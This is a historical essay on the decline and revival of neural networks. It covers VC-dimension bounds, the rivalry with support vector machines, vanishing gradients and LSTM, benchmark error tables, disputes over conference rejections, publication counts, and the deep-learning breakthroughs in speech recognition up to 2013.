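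Vapnik's more general guarantee uses a measure of a machine's flexibility, the VC dimension $h$. This is the largest number of examples for which some setting of the machine produces every possible labelling. With $n$ training examples, the following holds with 95 percent probability:

$$\text{test error} \ \le\ \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h} + 1\right) + \ln 80}{n}}.$$

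In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik argued that a designer should limit a classifier's flexibility as well as its training error, and illustrated this with zip codes. A wide gap between the two classes limits $h$, the measure of flexibility, even when there are billions of features. If no example vector is longer than $R$ and each side of the gap is $\gamma$ wide, $h$ is at most about $R^2/\gamma^2$. The same ratio limits the number of corrections in Rosenblatt's training.

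The formula gave no useful guarantee to people training neural networks. LeNet-5, the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, had about 60,000 weights and was trained on 60,000 examples. If $h$ was roughly equal to the number of weights, the square root comes to 1.3. That limits the error rate only to 130 percent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. The network's actual error rate was below 1 percent. A theorist could reasonably prefer a method with a guarantee, but the lack of one was not evidence that the network would fail. The guarantees for support vector machines were often loose too, and in practice most users chose their settings by testing on held-out data, as network researchers did.

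### Local minima, tuning and small datasets

The most common objection to networks was that hill-climbing would get stuck in a poor local minimum. According to a recollection that Liu quotes, Hinton himself told Rumelhart in the early 1980s that backpropagation "wasn't really worth investigating" for this reason. He changed his mind only after trying it.

In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported that local minima did not seem to be a problem in practice, though they called this "somewhat of a theoretical mystery". But in *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the French original of *Neurons spike back*, a French pioneer of deep learning recalled that for years supporters of support vector machines met every paper with the same complaint, "it's not convex". LeCun answered them in a 2007 talk titled "Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?", arguing that when experiments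 repeatedly show something that theory can't guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

The complaint about hand tuning was better founded. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that perhaps five laboratories in the world knew how to train these networks, and that his own had tried and failed. In a 2021 interview reproduced in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (2024), Peter Norvig remembered researchers discussing what to change for the sake of "sample number 347". His interviewer recalled that Daphne Koller, a Stanford specialist in probabilistic models, had told him around 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but too ad hoc to be worth focusing on.

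That is a second-hand memory, some 18 years old. If it's accurate, at least one leading researcher knew that networks were ahead on this task and still advised against them. The advice had some basis, since a lead gained by adjusting a system to a single set of digits for years may not carry over to other problems. But that concern was also a reason to try networks on other problems, which was hard to do if few people knew how to train them.

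Hinton argued in 2012 that labelled datasets had been hundreds of times too small for neural networks, and computers thousands of times too slow. He thought support vector machines suited the problems statisticians usually study, with fewer than a hundred measurements per example, a lot of noise and a simple underlying pattern. Images and speech have far more measurements and a complicated structure, so the main difficulty is finding good features, which a support vector machine can't learn.

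### Vanishing gradients

Hinton's list of real problems also included error signals that died out on their way back through a deep network. Imagine ten layers with one sigmoid unit each. By the chain rule, the signal that reaches the bottom is the signal at the top multiplied by

$$\prod_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\sigma'(s_k), \qquad \text{where } \sigma'(s_k) \le \tfrac14.$$

Ignoring the weights, at most $(1/4)^{10}$ of the signal gets through, or about one millionth. The last layers therefore learn while the first ones hardly change from their random starting values.

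Weights of 4 would offset the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4, but only while each unit's sum stays near zero, where the curve is steepest. Large weights tend to push the sums away from zero. At a sum of 4 the slope is 0.018, so even with a weight of 4 only 7 percent of the error signal passes through that layer. If the weights are larger than 4 and the sums stay near zero, the signal grows at every layer and training becomes unstable.

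Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, and Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an analysis in English in 1994. The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own outputs back in as inputs. For training purposes, a recurrent network that reads 100 words has 100 layers. The sigmoid's derivative is at most one quarter at each layer, so over 100 layers these factors alone reduce the training signal by a factor of at least about $10^{60}$.

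Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a solution in 1997, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It contains memory cells whose contents $c$ change only by addition:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is new information, and $i_t$ is a "gate" between 0 and 1 that decides how much of it to store. The slope of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is exactly 1, so the error signal can travel back along the cell through any number of steps without shrinking. The network learns from examples when to open its gates. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments, LSTM networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a second factor that multiplies $c_{t-1}$ and lets the cell forget. If that factor is 0.99, 37 percent of the signal remains after 100 steps.

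Convolutional networks were less affected, partly because they had few layers. LeCun's group had also replaced the sigmoid with a curve whose slope is about 1.14 at its centre. A newcomer could easily miss this sort of detail, which helps to explain why so few laboratories could get deep networks to learn.

### The error rates

LeCun and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. They had built it by mixing two government collections of handwritten digits, one from Census Bureau employees and the other from high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read.

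The best results on MNIST kept improving after 1998. Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf set a new record for support vector machines in 2002. Simard, who had moved to Microsoft, worked with Dave Steinkraus and John Platt to beat it with a convolutional network in 2003. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, working with LeCun, improved slightly on that in 2006.

The other benchmark in the table on which support vector machines did better is Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. Researchers usually trained on 30 pictures of each kind. Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce tested a support vector machine on it in 2006, using hand-designed image features. In 2007, Ranzato and colleagues published results for features that a convolutional network had learned. NORB, which LeCun, Fu Jie Huang and Bottou introduced in 2004, consists of pictures of 50 toys taken from many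 angles.

| Test | Neural network, errors (%) | Support vector machine, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1998, nothing about images built in | 2.95 | 1.4 (1.1 in another version) |
| MNIST 1998, convolutional design | 0.95 | – |
| MNIST 1998, with extra shifted or distorted digits | 0.8 (0.7 for three networks combined) | 1.0, later 0.8 |
| MNIST 2002–2003 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| MNIST 2006 | 0.39 | – |
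| NORB toys, plain backgrounds, 2004 | about 7 | about 13 |
| Caltech-101 photographs, 2006–2007 | 46 | 35 |

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. An error rate of 0.8 percent is 80 mistakes in 10,000, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 9. The difference in the first row is real. When neither method had any built-in knowledge of images, the network made at least twice as many mistakes as the support vector machine, and it took more skill to train. Someone with a table of a few thousand medical records and no idea of its structure was right to choose a support vector machine.

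The case for preferring support vector machines was much weaker for images. On MNIST, convolutional networks matched or slightly beat them throughout. The standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, while LeNet-5, with about 345,000 connections, needed roughly a fortieth as many. On Caltech-101 the network did clearly worse, but it had 30 examples of each object to learn from, compared with about 6,000 of each digit in MNIST. The NORB result, already in print by then, suggested that the number of examples mattered, but a researcher who looked only at Caltech-101 could reasonably conclude that learned features were inferior.

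LeCun recalled in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that convolutional networks always held the best MNIST results, with support vector machines "coming very close". The table mostly supports this. He told Mitchell that the field was "completely wrong methodologically" to favour a method because its theory was easier when another worked better. His criticism is fair for handwriting, but the networks that worked better were convolutional ones applied to images, and most networks that other people trained were the ordinary kind in the table's first row.

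Both sides had seen the results. LeCun, Jackel, Guyon, Cortes and Vapnik had co-written an earlier comparison with six others, *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995). Koch and Peterson (2024) write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that AI research had by then come to judge methods by their scores on shared datasets, at the expense of values such as theoretical consistency. That may be true of the period as a whole, but in digit recognition the better score did not win people over, and theory evidently still counted for a lot when two methods scored similarly.

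### The Jackel–Vapnik wagers

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, recorded in a document that Hinton showed at the end of his lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, in terms of conditions and bounds, why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks.

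Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Jackel lost because no such theory existed in 2000. Vapnik lost because by 2005 a convolutional network had held the MNIST record for two years. Hinton thought both men had wrongly blamed a lack of theory for holding networks back, when the real limits were the size of computers and datasets.

Vapnik was right that the theory would not arrive in time, and he apparently expected people to abandon a method they couldn't explain. He was probably not just following the crowd, since he worked in the department that built the digit reader, co-authored the comparison of error rates, and had his own reasons for doubting that networks had a future. He held to his general view for decades. In a 2018 lecture reported in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture*, he still maintained that learning machines need clever ways of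 analysing data more than they need big data.

### What became of the objections

Of the supposed problems with neural networks, local minima turned out to matter least. LeCun and colleagues had guessed in 1998 that oversized networks have so many "extra dimensions" that there is nearly always a way around an obstacle. At a local minimum, the error has to rise in every direction. If the error at a flat spot were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, then with 60,000 weights the chance of it rising in all of them would be $2^{-60{,}000}$. This is only a rough guide, because the directions in a real network aren't independent.

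Later results mostly support the guess. Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that deep networks with purely linear units have no bad local minima. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found in 2018 that small two-layer networks with more realistic units do have them, but that adding one or two extra units made training much less likely to end up in one. The same year, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel method, which is a convex problem. In that limit the two rival methods from Bell Labs coincide, but real networks are finite and learn features that the limit leaves out. According to Communications of the ACM, bad local minima are rare in practice and larger networks are easier to train.

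The 1998 paper also gave a counterexample to the fear that networks with too many weights would merely memorise their examples. An ordinary network with 1,000 hidden units had about 795,000 weights and 60,000 training examples, yet it did slightly better on new digits than one with 300 hidden units. LeCun and colleagues called this a mystery too. The survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a much later experiment in which researchers gave networks the 50,000 training pictures of a standard dataset with random labels. Some of the networks learned every label, which is possible only by memorising. Yet networks of the same kind classify new pictures well when trained on the true labels. Vapnik's formula can't explain this because it gives no useful guarantee for machines that flexible.

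Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the old theory describes only part of how a model's error on new examples changes as the model grows. The error first falls and then rises, as the theory predicts, but it can fall again once the model is big enough to fit all its training data. No complete theory yet explains why large networks do so well on new examples, so the question in Jackel's bet remains partly open. Researchers kept asking for such a theory for years. In a 2026 interview with AIhub, a researcher recalled that purely experimental work on how deep networks learn was still "strange and controversial" in 2018, and that one reviewer disliked a paper partly because it had no proof.

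Fairly simple changes fixed vanishing gradients. One was to use units that output zero below a threshold and rise above it with a slope of exactly 1. Better starting weights keep the signal at about the same size from layer to layer. Very deep networks also add each layer's input to its output, much as an LSTM cell adds to its memory. Shared software now includes most of these techniques, so beginners no longer have to learn them from one of five laboratories.

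The objection about small datasets lasted longest. For tables with a few thousand rows, methods other than neural networks remained the usual choice well after 2012. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a network trained on millions of artificial tables beat the best of those methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

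## How marginal neural network research was in the 2000s

By 2000 the leading machine-learning conferences favoured support vector machines and probabilistic models. The few researchers who stayed with neural networks recall that they could hardly get their work published over the next ten years. Two large counts of publications seem to conflict on how marginal the field was. One shows neural networks out of favour until a sudden jump in 2013, while the other shows connectionist work well ahead of symbolic AI from the mid-1990s.

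### The rejected papers

Most of the rejection stories come from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton listed three in the award lecture in June 2019. He said that in 2007 the NIPS conference rejected one of his papers because it had already accepted one on deep learning and a second would be excessive. Around 2009, a reviewer told Bengio that papers about neural networks did not belong at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Around 2010, a reviewer for CVPR, the main American conference on computer vision, rejected a paper by LeCun that beat the best published results, because the system had learned everything and so the paper added nothing to the understanding of vision.

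Hinton told two of these stories second-hand, and the published record doesn't fit the first one well. The proceedings of NIPS 2007 contain at least three papers with "deep belief net" or "deep belief networks" in the title. Hinton co-wrote one and LeCun another. Someone on the committee may well have given Hinton that reason, but the conference did not limit itself to one paper on the subject. Cardon and colleagues also report that NIPS refused papers by Hinton, LeCun and Bengio's circle that year. The group responded by holding its own session at a Hyatt hotel in Vancouver and took participants there by coach.

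Cardon and colleagues anonymously interviewed three French researchers involved in the revival of neural networks. One, who worked in computer vision, said that until 2010 nobody could get a paper accepted after admitting that it used a neural network. When LeCun came to this researcher's laboratory as a visiting professor, someone had to volunteer to eat with him because nobody wanted to.

The same researcher also explained why LeCun's colleagues were unimpressed. LeCun would tell them that his ten-layer network did as well as their methods. They would ask what was new, since it worked no better than his last one, and he would answer that there wasn't enough data. Reviewers often reject a paper in which a familiar method only matches the competition, even if they have no prejudice against neural networks.

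### LeCun's letter to CVPR

The best-documented case is from early 2012, when LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR in a letter that soon circulated online. He called the reviewers "clueless, or negatively biased, or both" and said he was giving up on computer vision conferences. According to the letter, the paper's system beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times as fast as competing methods. It used no hand-designed features, and he was amazed that the reviewers had counted this against it.

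CVPR's call for papers, *Official CFP*, promised double-blind reviewing, so the reviewers were not supposed to know that the paper was LeCun's, but they could see its method. Any bias was therefore more likely to be against learned features than against LeCun personally.

LeCun planned to send the paper to ICML instead. In his letter, he named its two main ideas, "purity tree" and "optimal cover". Both terms appear in the title of a paper his group published at ICML in June 2012, *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*. Scene parsing means labelling every pixel of a photograph as road, sky, building and so on. The bad reviews hardly delayed the work, because ICML began only ten days after CVPR that summer, but LeCun wrote that such reviews demoralised his students.

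The letter closely resembles Hinton's story about the CVPR reviewer "around 2010". In both, the paper beat the best published results and a reviewer objected that everything was learned. They may describe the same rejection, with Hinton's date off by two years.

LeCun was an insider at CVPR. He had been one of its programme chairs in 2006, and it had published his group's results on the NORB toy images in 2004 and on Caltech-101 in 2007. In his letter, he acknowledged that the senior members who oversee reviewing had rescued quite a few of his papers. It seems that ordinary reviewers were harder on papers about learned features, but that senior members sometimes corrected for this.

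### How often everyone's papers were rejected

These conferences rejected most submissions. NIPS accepted 198 of 717 in 2003, or about 28 percent, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview*. The slides of *How to get your CVPR paper rejected* give almost the same rate for the 2012 European Conference on Computer Vision, which had 1,437 submissions. At that rate, an author of average ability who submits three papers has a 37 percent chance of having all three rejected. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun submitted dozens of papers in the 2000s, so they would have had many rejected even by reviewers who liked neural networks.

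Reviewing was also erratic. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, including Corinna Cortes, had two committees separately review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

Researchers in other areas told similar stories. One author who answered ICML's 2012 survey complained that conferences almost always rejected "really novel" papers, including some that had won awards or been accepted by major journals. In the comments on *An ICML reject*, a blog post about a rejected paper, one researcher recalled a journal turning down a five-line algorithm on the grounds that it was identical to an existing one. The two algorithms often behaved in opposite ways, and the editor reversed the decision. The same researcher nearly had another paper, which formally defined intelligence, rejected because a reviewer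 thought an earlier work had already done this, though that work never used the word "intelligence".

These complaints make the rejections themselves weak evidence of prejudice, but the reasons reviewers gave are better evidence. A reviewer who thinks neural networks have no place at a machine-learning conference has judged the paper by its subject, and a low acceptance rate can't explain that judgment. But only the people who received these reviews have described them, usually years later and after they had won the argument.

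Hinton later said of this period that "the three of us all knew" neural networks would be the answer. Deep Dojo quotes the interview, which KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015) dates to NIPS 2014, two years after AlexNet. He was speaking with hindsight, and researchers who were equally sure of methods that never worked are rarely interviewed about them. On the same occasion, LeCun was more generous to the doubters and pointed out that computer vision had only small datasets in the earlier period, with a few thousand training examples.

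Retellings have also exaggerated how marginal the field was. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* described neural networks in the 1980s, when LeCun was a student, as "practically a dead field" and "taboo". Readers of *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), a blog post that reproduced the passage, were sceptical, and one pointed out that the field can't have been so dead if Bell Labs hired LeCun to work on it. The description fits American computer science departments around 1980 much better than it fits the field at the end of the decade, when neural network conferences drew well over a thousand people.

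### The word "neural"

In 2000, the organisers of NIPS pointed out that having "neural networks" in the title of a submission correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" (a way of approximating difficult probabilities) correlated positively. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt report this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, the 2003 paper that set a new record on MNIST.

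This is better evidence than the anecdotes because it covers all the submissions to a conference and because Simard and colleagues reported it well before neural networks became dominant. It still doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased. The boom of the late 1980s had drawn in thousands of people, and many of them must still have been submitting papers that applied a standard network to another dataset. If the strongest researchers had moved to newer methods, papers about neural networks would have done worse even with fair reviewers. Separating bias from differences in quality would have required showing reviewers the same paper under different titles.

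Authors could improve their chances by using different terms. According to Cardon and colleagues, Rumelhart's group had done this in the 1980s, when it chose the name "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. They credit Hinton with introducing the term "deep learning" in 2006, and note that his circle began to call support vector machines "shallow". In his letter to CVPR, LeCun wrote about "feature learning". IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) mentions a summer school that LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford named "Deep Learning, Feature Learning".

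The same year, LeCun and Bengio founded their own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. The name again avoids the word "neural", but "representation", like "deep", also described what these researchers thought was special about their networks. As KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) explains, a deep network learns to represent the raw data and to classify it at the same time, while traditional machine learning concentrated on the classifying.

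Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, statisticians rather than neural network advocates, wrote in a 2016 textbook that new inventions of the mid-1990s had "somewhat sidelined" neural networks, which became "passé" until they returned after 2010. *The big deal about neural networks* (2016) quotes the passage, where they also admit that statisticians first reacted to neural networks by asking "What's the big deal?", because they saw a network as just one more nonlinear model. Neither had a grievance over a rejected paper, and their "somewhat sidelined" is much milder than LeCun's or Hinton's account.

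### The Canadian programme and the Swiss group

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities to work on long-term questions, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it, and LeCun and Bengio were members. It aimed to work out how brains learn to perceive and to build machines that learn in similar ways, so it also included neuroscientists and specialists in human and computer vision. It was open to rival methods, and a workshop that year included a talk by Radford Neal, a Toronto statistician known for Bayesian methods, which were among those displacing neural networks.

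CIFAR mostly paid for meetings and some of its members' research time, not for laboratories or large computers. Cardon and colleagues, who give no figure for CIFAR's budget, overstate its financial role when they describe it as the only major supporter of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio's small group. DARPA, for example, was also paying LeCun's laboratory at New York University in those years to develop an off-road robot that used a convolutional network to identify where it could drive.

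CIFAR gave the group regular contact with people who took the work seriously. The neural network researchers of the 1960s had nothing like this, and once two of the three main groups had given up, hardly anyone was left to pass on what they had learned about training networks. In the 2000s, only a handful of laboratories could train deep networks, and CIFAR's programme kept at least three of them in touch.

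Neural network research would have survived without CIFAR, however, because Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, had no part in the programme. Communications of the ACM lists Lugano with Toronto, New York and Montreal among the places where development continued. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a survey of deep learning in *Nature*, and Schmidhuber objected that it ignored other researchers' earlier work, including his own. His reply, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, describes a line of deep networks going back to the early 1990s, funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation and others.

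One of the earliest was a stack of recurrent networks that he called a neural history compressor. The lowest network learns to predict the next item in a sequence. It passes on only the items it fails to predict, so the network above gets a shorter sequence and can connect events that are further apart. Each higher network does the same. A separate step then trains the lowest network to imitate the one above, so that a single network combines what both have learned.

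Schmidhuber was arguing about who deserved credit, so he had a strong motive to stress how early and continuous his work was. But support from a national funding agency is easy to check, and it makes it hard to believe that nobody would fund deep networks before 2006. The people who remember no support were mostly describing North America and France.

### Two counts of publications

Cardon and colleagues used the Web of Science, a database of academic publications in all fields. In February 2018 they collected 106,278 publications that contained connectionist terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron" or "deep learning", and 65,522 that contained symbolic ones such as "expert system", "theorem prover" or "Prolog", a programming language based on logic. They compared how many cited publications each collection had in each period from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the size of the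 database. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, but connectionism was clearly ahead from the mid-1990s, when what their article calls a "colossal" winter for neural networks was beginning.

Koch and Peterson looked at about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading venues, including NIPS, ICML, the main computer vision conferences, and several conferences on language, data mining and web search. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI and estimated how fast new papers on each were appearing. Work on support vector machines began to grow rapidly in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models became strong rivals to them in the 2000s. Work on neural networks had no comparable growth until 2013, when it rose sharply.

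The LiteRate method treats papers as arriving at random around some underlying rate and looks for dates when that rate must have changed. If about 20 papers a year appear on some technique, chance alone will typically move the number up or down by four or five, so a year with 24 papers means little. If 60 appear the next year, the underlying rate has almost certainly risen. The jump in 2013 is likewise much too large to be an accident of which papers happened to get in.

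Koch and Peterson call the connectionists, who worked on neural networks, a "constant competitor" throughout the 1990s and 2000s. They think that most of the rival methods had roughly similar accuracy on the data then available. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, told them that the field was prone to fashions, and that each family of methods came into favor in turn because of its theory, results and publicity.

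### Why the counts disagree

The two counts compare neural networks with different rivals. Cardon and colleagues measure them against symbolic AI, whose commercial market had collapsed around 1990. Their symbolic and connectionist collections both leave out support vector machines, decision trees and most probabilistic models. Neural networks could therefore pull ahead of expert systems while losing badly to support vector machines, and the curve would show only the gain on expert systems. The article's map of the hundred most-cited authors in AI places Vapnik, a co-inventor of support vector machines, in the connectionist camp. That makes sense in a history that contrasts learning machines with written rules, but it hides the rivalry between neural networks and support vector machines, which mattered most in the 2000s.

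The two collections also cover very different parts of the literature. The connectionist collection is larger than Koch and Peterson's whole sample on all subjects, so at least 16,000 of its publications, and surely far more, must have appeared outside their 14 venues. Those venues include NIPS but none of the specialised neural network conferences or journals. Neural network researchers had had their own institutions since the late 1980s, when there were enough of them for two rival organisations to fight over who would run the conferences and journals, as The Scientist's *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field* reports.

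The Web of Science also covers papers by chemists, hydrologists and engineers who used a small neural network as a tool. The search terms probably favour these papers, because the list includes "artificial neural network" but not "neural network" alone. Scientists in other fields tend to write the longer phrase to avoid confusion with real neurons, while machine-learning researchers usually leave out "artificial".

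Citations can also mislead because they may come long after the work itself. The curve begins in 1935, and Cardon and colleagues link its early connectionist lead to a 1943 paper on networks of idealised neurons that deep learning researchers still cite. The curve therefore seems to place each cited work at its publication date, regardless of who cited it or when. If so, the 1997 paper on LSTM networks helps raise the connectionist curve for the 1990s, although most of its citations came after 2012. Part of the connectionist lead from the mid-1990s would then reflect the opinions of researchers in the 2010s rather than opinions at the time.

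Koch and Peterson's count of new papers has no such problem, but it depends more on what authors chose to call their work. If someone wrote about "energy-based models" or "feature learning" to get past reviewers, a search for neural network terms could miss the paper. Once neural networks were back in fashion, authors had good reason to use those terms again. Relabelling may therefore explain some of the jump in 2013, though probably not most of it.

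Neural networks were marginal at the conferences where machine-learning and computer vision researchers made their reputations, but not in business or in science and engineering as a whole, where thousands of people used them. In 2003, Simard and colleagues complained of a "confusing plethora" of neural network methods in the literature and in industry. But most of the networks were small, with one hidden layer. Deep networks were rare everywhere, and the counts don't include a separate figure for them before 2006, when the term "deep learning" came into use.

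Neither count shows why the leading conferences had so few neural network papers. Reviewers may have rejected them, or researchers may have stopped writing them because other methods gave better results for less effort. Only the submissions could settle this. The closest evidence is the correlation that NIPS found in 2000, which suggests that researchers were still submitting a fair number of neural network papers at the start of the decade and that these did worse than others. Whether or not the reviewers were biased, that result gave doctoral students who saw it good reason to choose another subject.

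## Speech recognition, ImageNet and the reversal, 2006–2013

Deep networks overtook the best existing methods in speech recognition between 2009 and 2012, and computer vision researchers switched to them over the next two years. The change began with a training method that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2006. Researchers soon found the method unnecessary, but by then it had brought people back to neural networks.

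### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 many researchers still believed that a network with many layers was too hard to train from random starting weights. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got around this by training each layer separately, mostly without labels. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler version of the 1985 Boltzmann machine in which units connect only to units in the other layer. The lower units $v_i$ hold the image. Each upper, or hidden, unit $h_j$ switches on with probability

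$$P(h_j = 1) = \sigma\Bigl(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\, v_i\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $b_j$ a constant. The same weights also work in the other direction, so the hidden units can produce an image. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It switches the hidden units on or off at random, with the probabilities above.
2. It reconstructs the image from the hidden units, and then works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
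3. It changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,\bigl(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{image}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size and the angle brackets stand for an average over a batch of images.

If a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for the real image, but the pixel is off in the reconstruction, the weight between them rises. The hidden unit is then more likely to switch the pixel on next time. To reconstruct images well, the hidden units must learn patterns that many images share, such as pen strokes. The program then freezes these weights and trains the next layer on the hidden units' activity, as if that were the image. No error signal has to cross more than one layer, so none can vanish. After this "pretraining", a final stage adjusts all the layers together.

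The network in the paper had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. After about a week of training, it misread 125 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, or 1.25 percent. The best support vector machine without built-in knowledge of images misread 140, a difference that could be due to chance. When Hinton and colleagues trained the network for six more weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12 and 1.31 percent. Convolutional networks trained on distorted digits already had an error rate of 0.4 percent, so the score can't have been the main reason for interest in the paper. The error rate of ordinary backpropagation had also fallen, from 2.95 percent in 1998 to about 1.5 percent, partly because of smaller starting weights and gentler training.

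Learning without labels seemed to offer a way around the shortage of labelled data. A label that picks out one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits of information, so 60,000 labels carry about 200,000 bits, which is very little for setting 1.7 million weights. An image takes far more bits to describe, so a network that learns to reproduce images gets more information from each example, and nobody has to label the images.

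The method also came with a proof that, under certain conditions, adding a layer never lowers a bound on the probability the model assigns to its training data. The proof may have helped in a field that valued theory. Hinton and colleagues admitted that the quick reconstruction in step 2 voids this guarantee.

Graham Taylor, then one of Hinton's doctoral students, told *Physics Today*, "It was kind of a hacky thing, but it worked." Computer vision researchers were less impressed. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who was a sceptic, recalls in *Communications of the ACM* that learning without labels had little success on the benchmarks his field cared about.

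### The speech results

Speech recognisers of the 2000s cut a recording into short frames and scored how well each frame matched each of several thousand fragments of speech sounds. The scores came from Gaussian mixture models, which describe the typical sound of each fragment as a sum of bell-shaped curves. A hidden Markov model, which describes how likely one fragment is to follow another, then helped to find the most probable words. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint article by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reports that some researchers had used networks with one hidden layer for the scoring around 1990, but that the gain was too small to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures.

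In 2009 the Toronto group replaced the mixtures with a pretrained network of up to eight hidden layers. On TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, a six-layer version got 22.4 percent of the speech sounds wrong. The best earlier single system, which Li Deng had developed at Microsoft, got 24.8 percent wrong. This alone was not a strong case for networks, since IBM researchers reached 21.7 percent at about the same time by refining the old method. But according to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013), Microsoft's analysis showed that Deng's system and the network made very different mistakes. That suggested the network had learned something the older system missed, and Deng became one of the first converts.

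Microsoft, Google and IBM then tried deep networks on much larger tasks. The error rates below are percentages of words, except for Bing, where they are percentages of whole sentences.

| Test | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures, errors (%) | Deep network, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Switchboard telephone calls, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 |
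| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 (with far more training speech) | 12.3 |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |

The improvement is modest on broadcast news but very large on Switchboard, for a test on which researchers had competed for years. An elaborate version of the old method needed 2,000 hours of speech to reach 18.6 percent on the 2003 test, about what the network achieved with 309 hours.

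The Switchboard experiments also show why the networks of the 1990s had failed to catch on. A network with one very wide hidden layer had an error rate of 26.0 percent on the 2000 test, worse than the mixtures. Adding the neighbouring frames to its input lowered the rate to 22.4 percent. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights, about 45 million, had a rate of 17.1 percent. The extra layers removed almost a quarter of the errors, although the universal approximation theorem had led some people to think that one hidden layer was enough.

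Speech researchers could adopt networks without rebuilding their systems, because the network took over the scoring and left the search for words largely unchanged. The network still depended on the old method to label its training frames. According to Communications of the ACM, one of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) notes that deep networks were central to nearly all leading speech recognisers by June 2014. The experiments in the table all predate the ImageNet result of October 2012, so speech researchers had changed their minds because of results in their own field.

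### Why pretraining proved unnecessary

Researchers at Microsoft used the Bing task to compare the value of labelled and unlabelled speech. Their network got 69.6 percent of sentences right with 24 hours of training data. Doubling the pretraining speech without adding labels raised accuracy to 69.8 percent, while doubling the labelled speech raised it to 71.7 percent. On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers.

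Deng and colleagues concluded that, with plenty of labelled data, pretraining mainly gave the starting weights about the right scale. Suppose each unit adds up 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, with random weights of typical size $s$. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of

$$s\sqrt{1000} \approx 32\,s.$$

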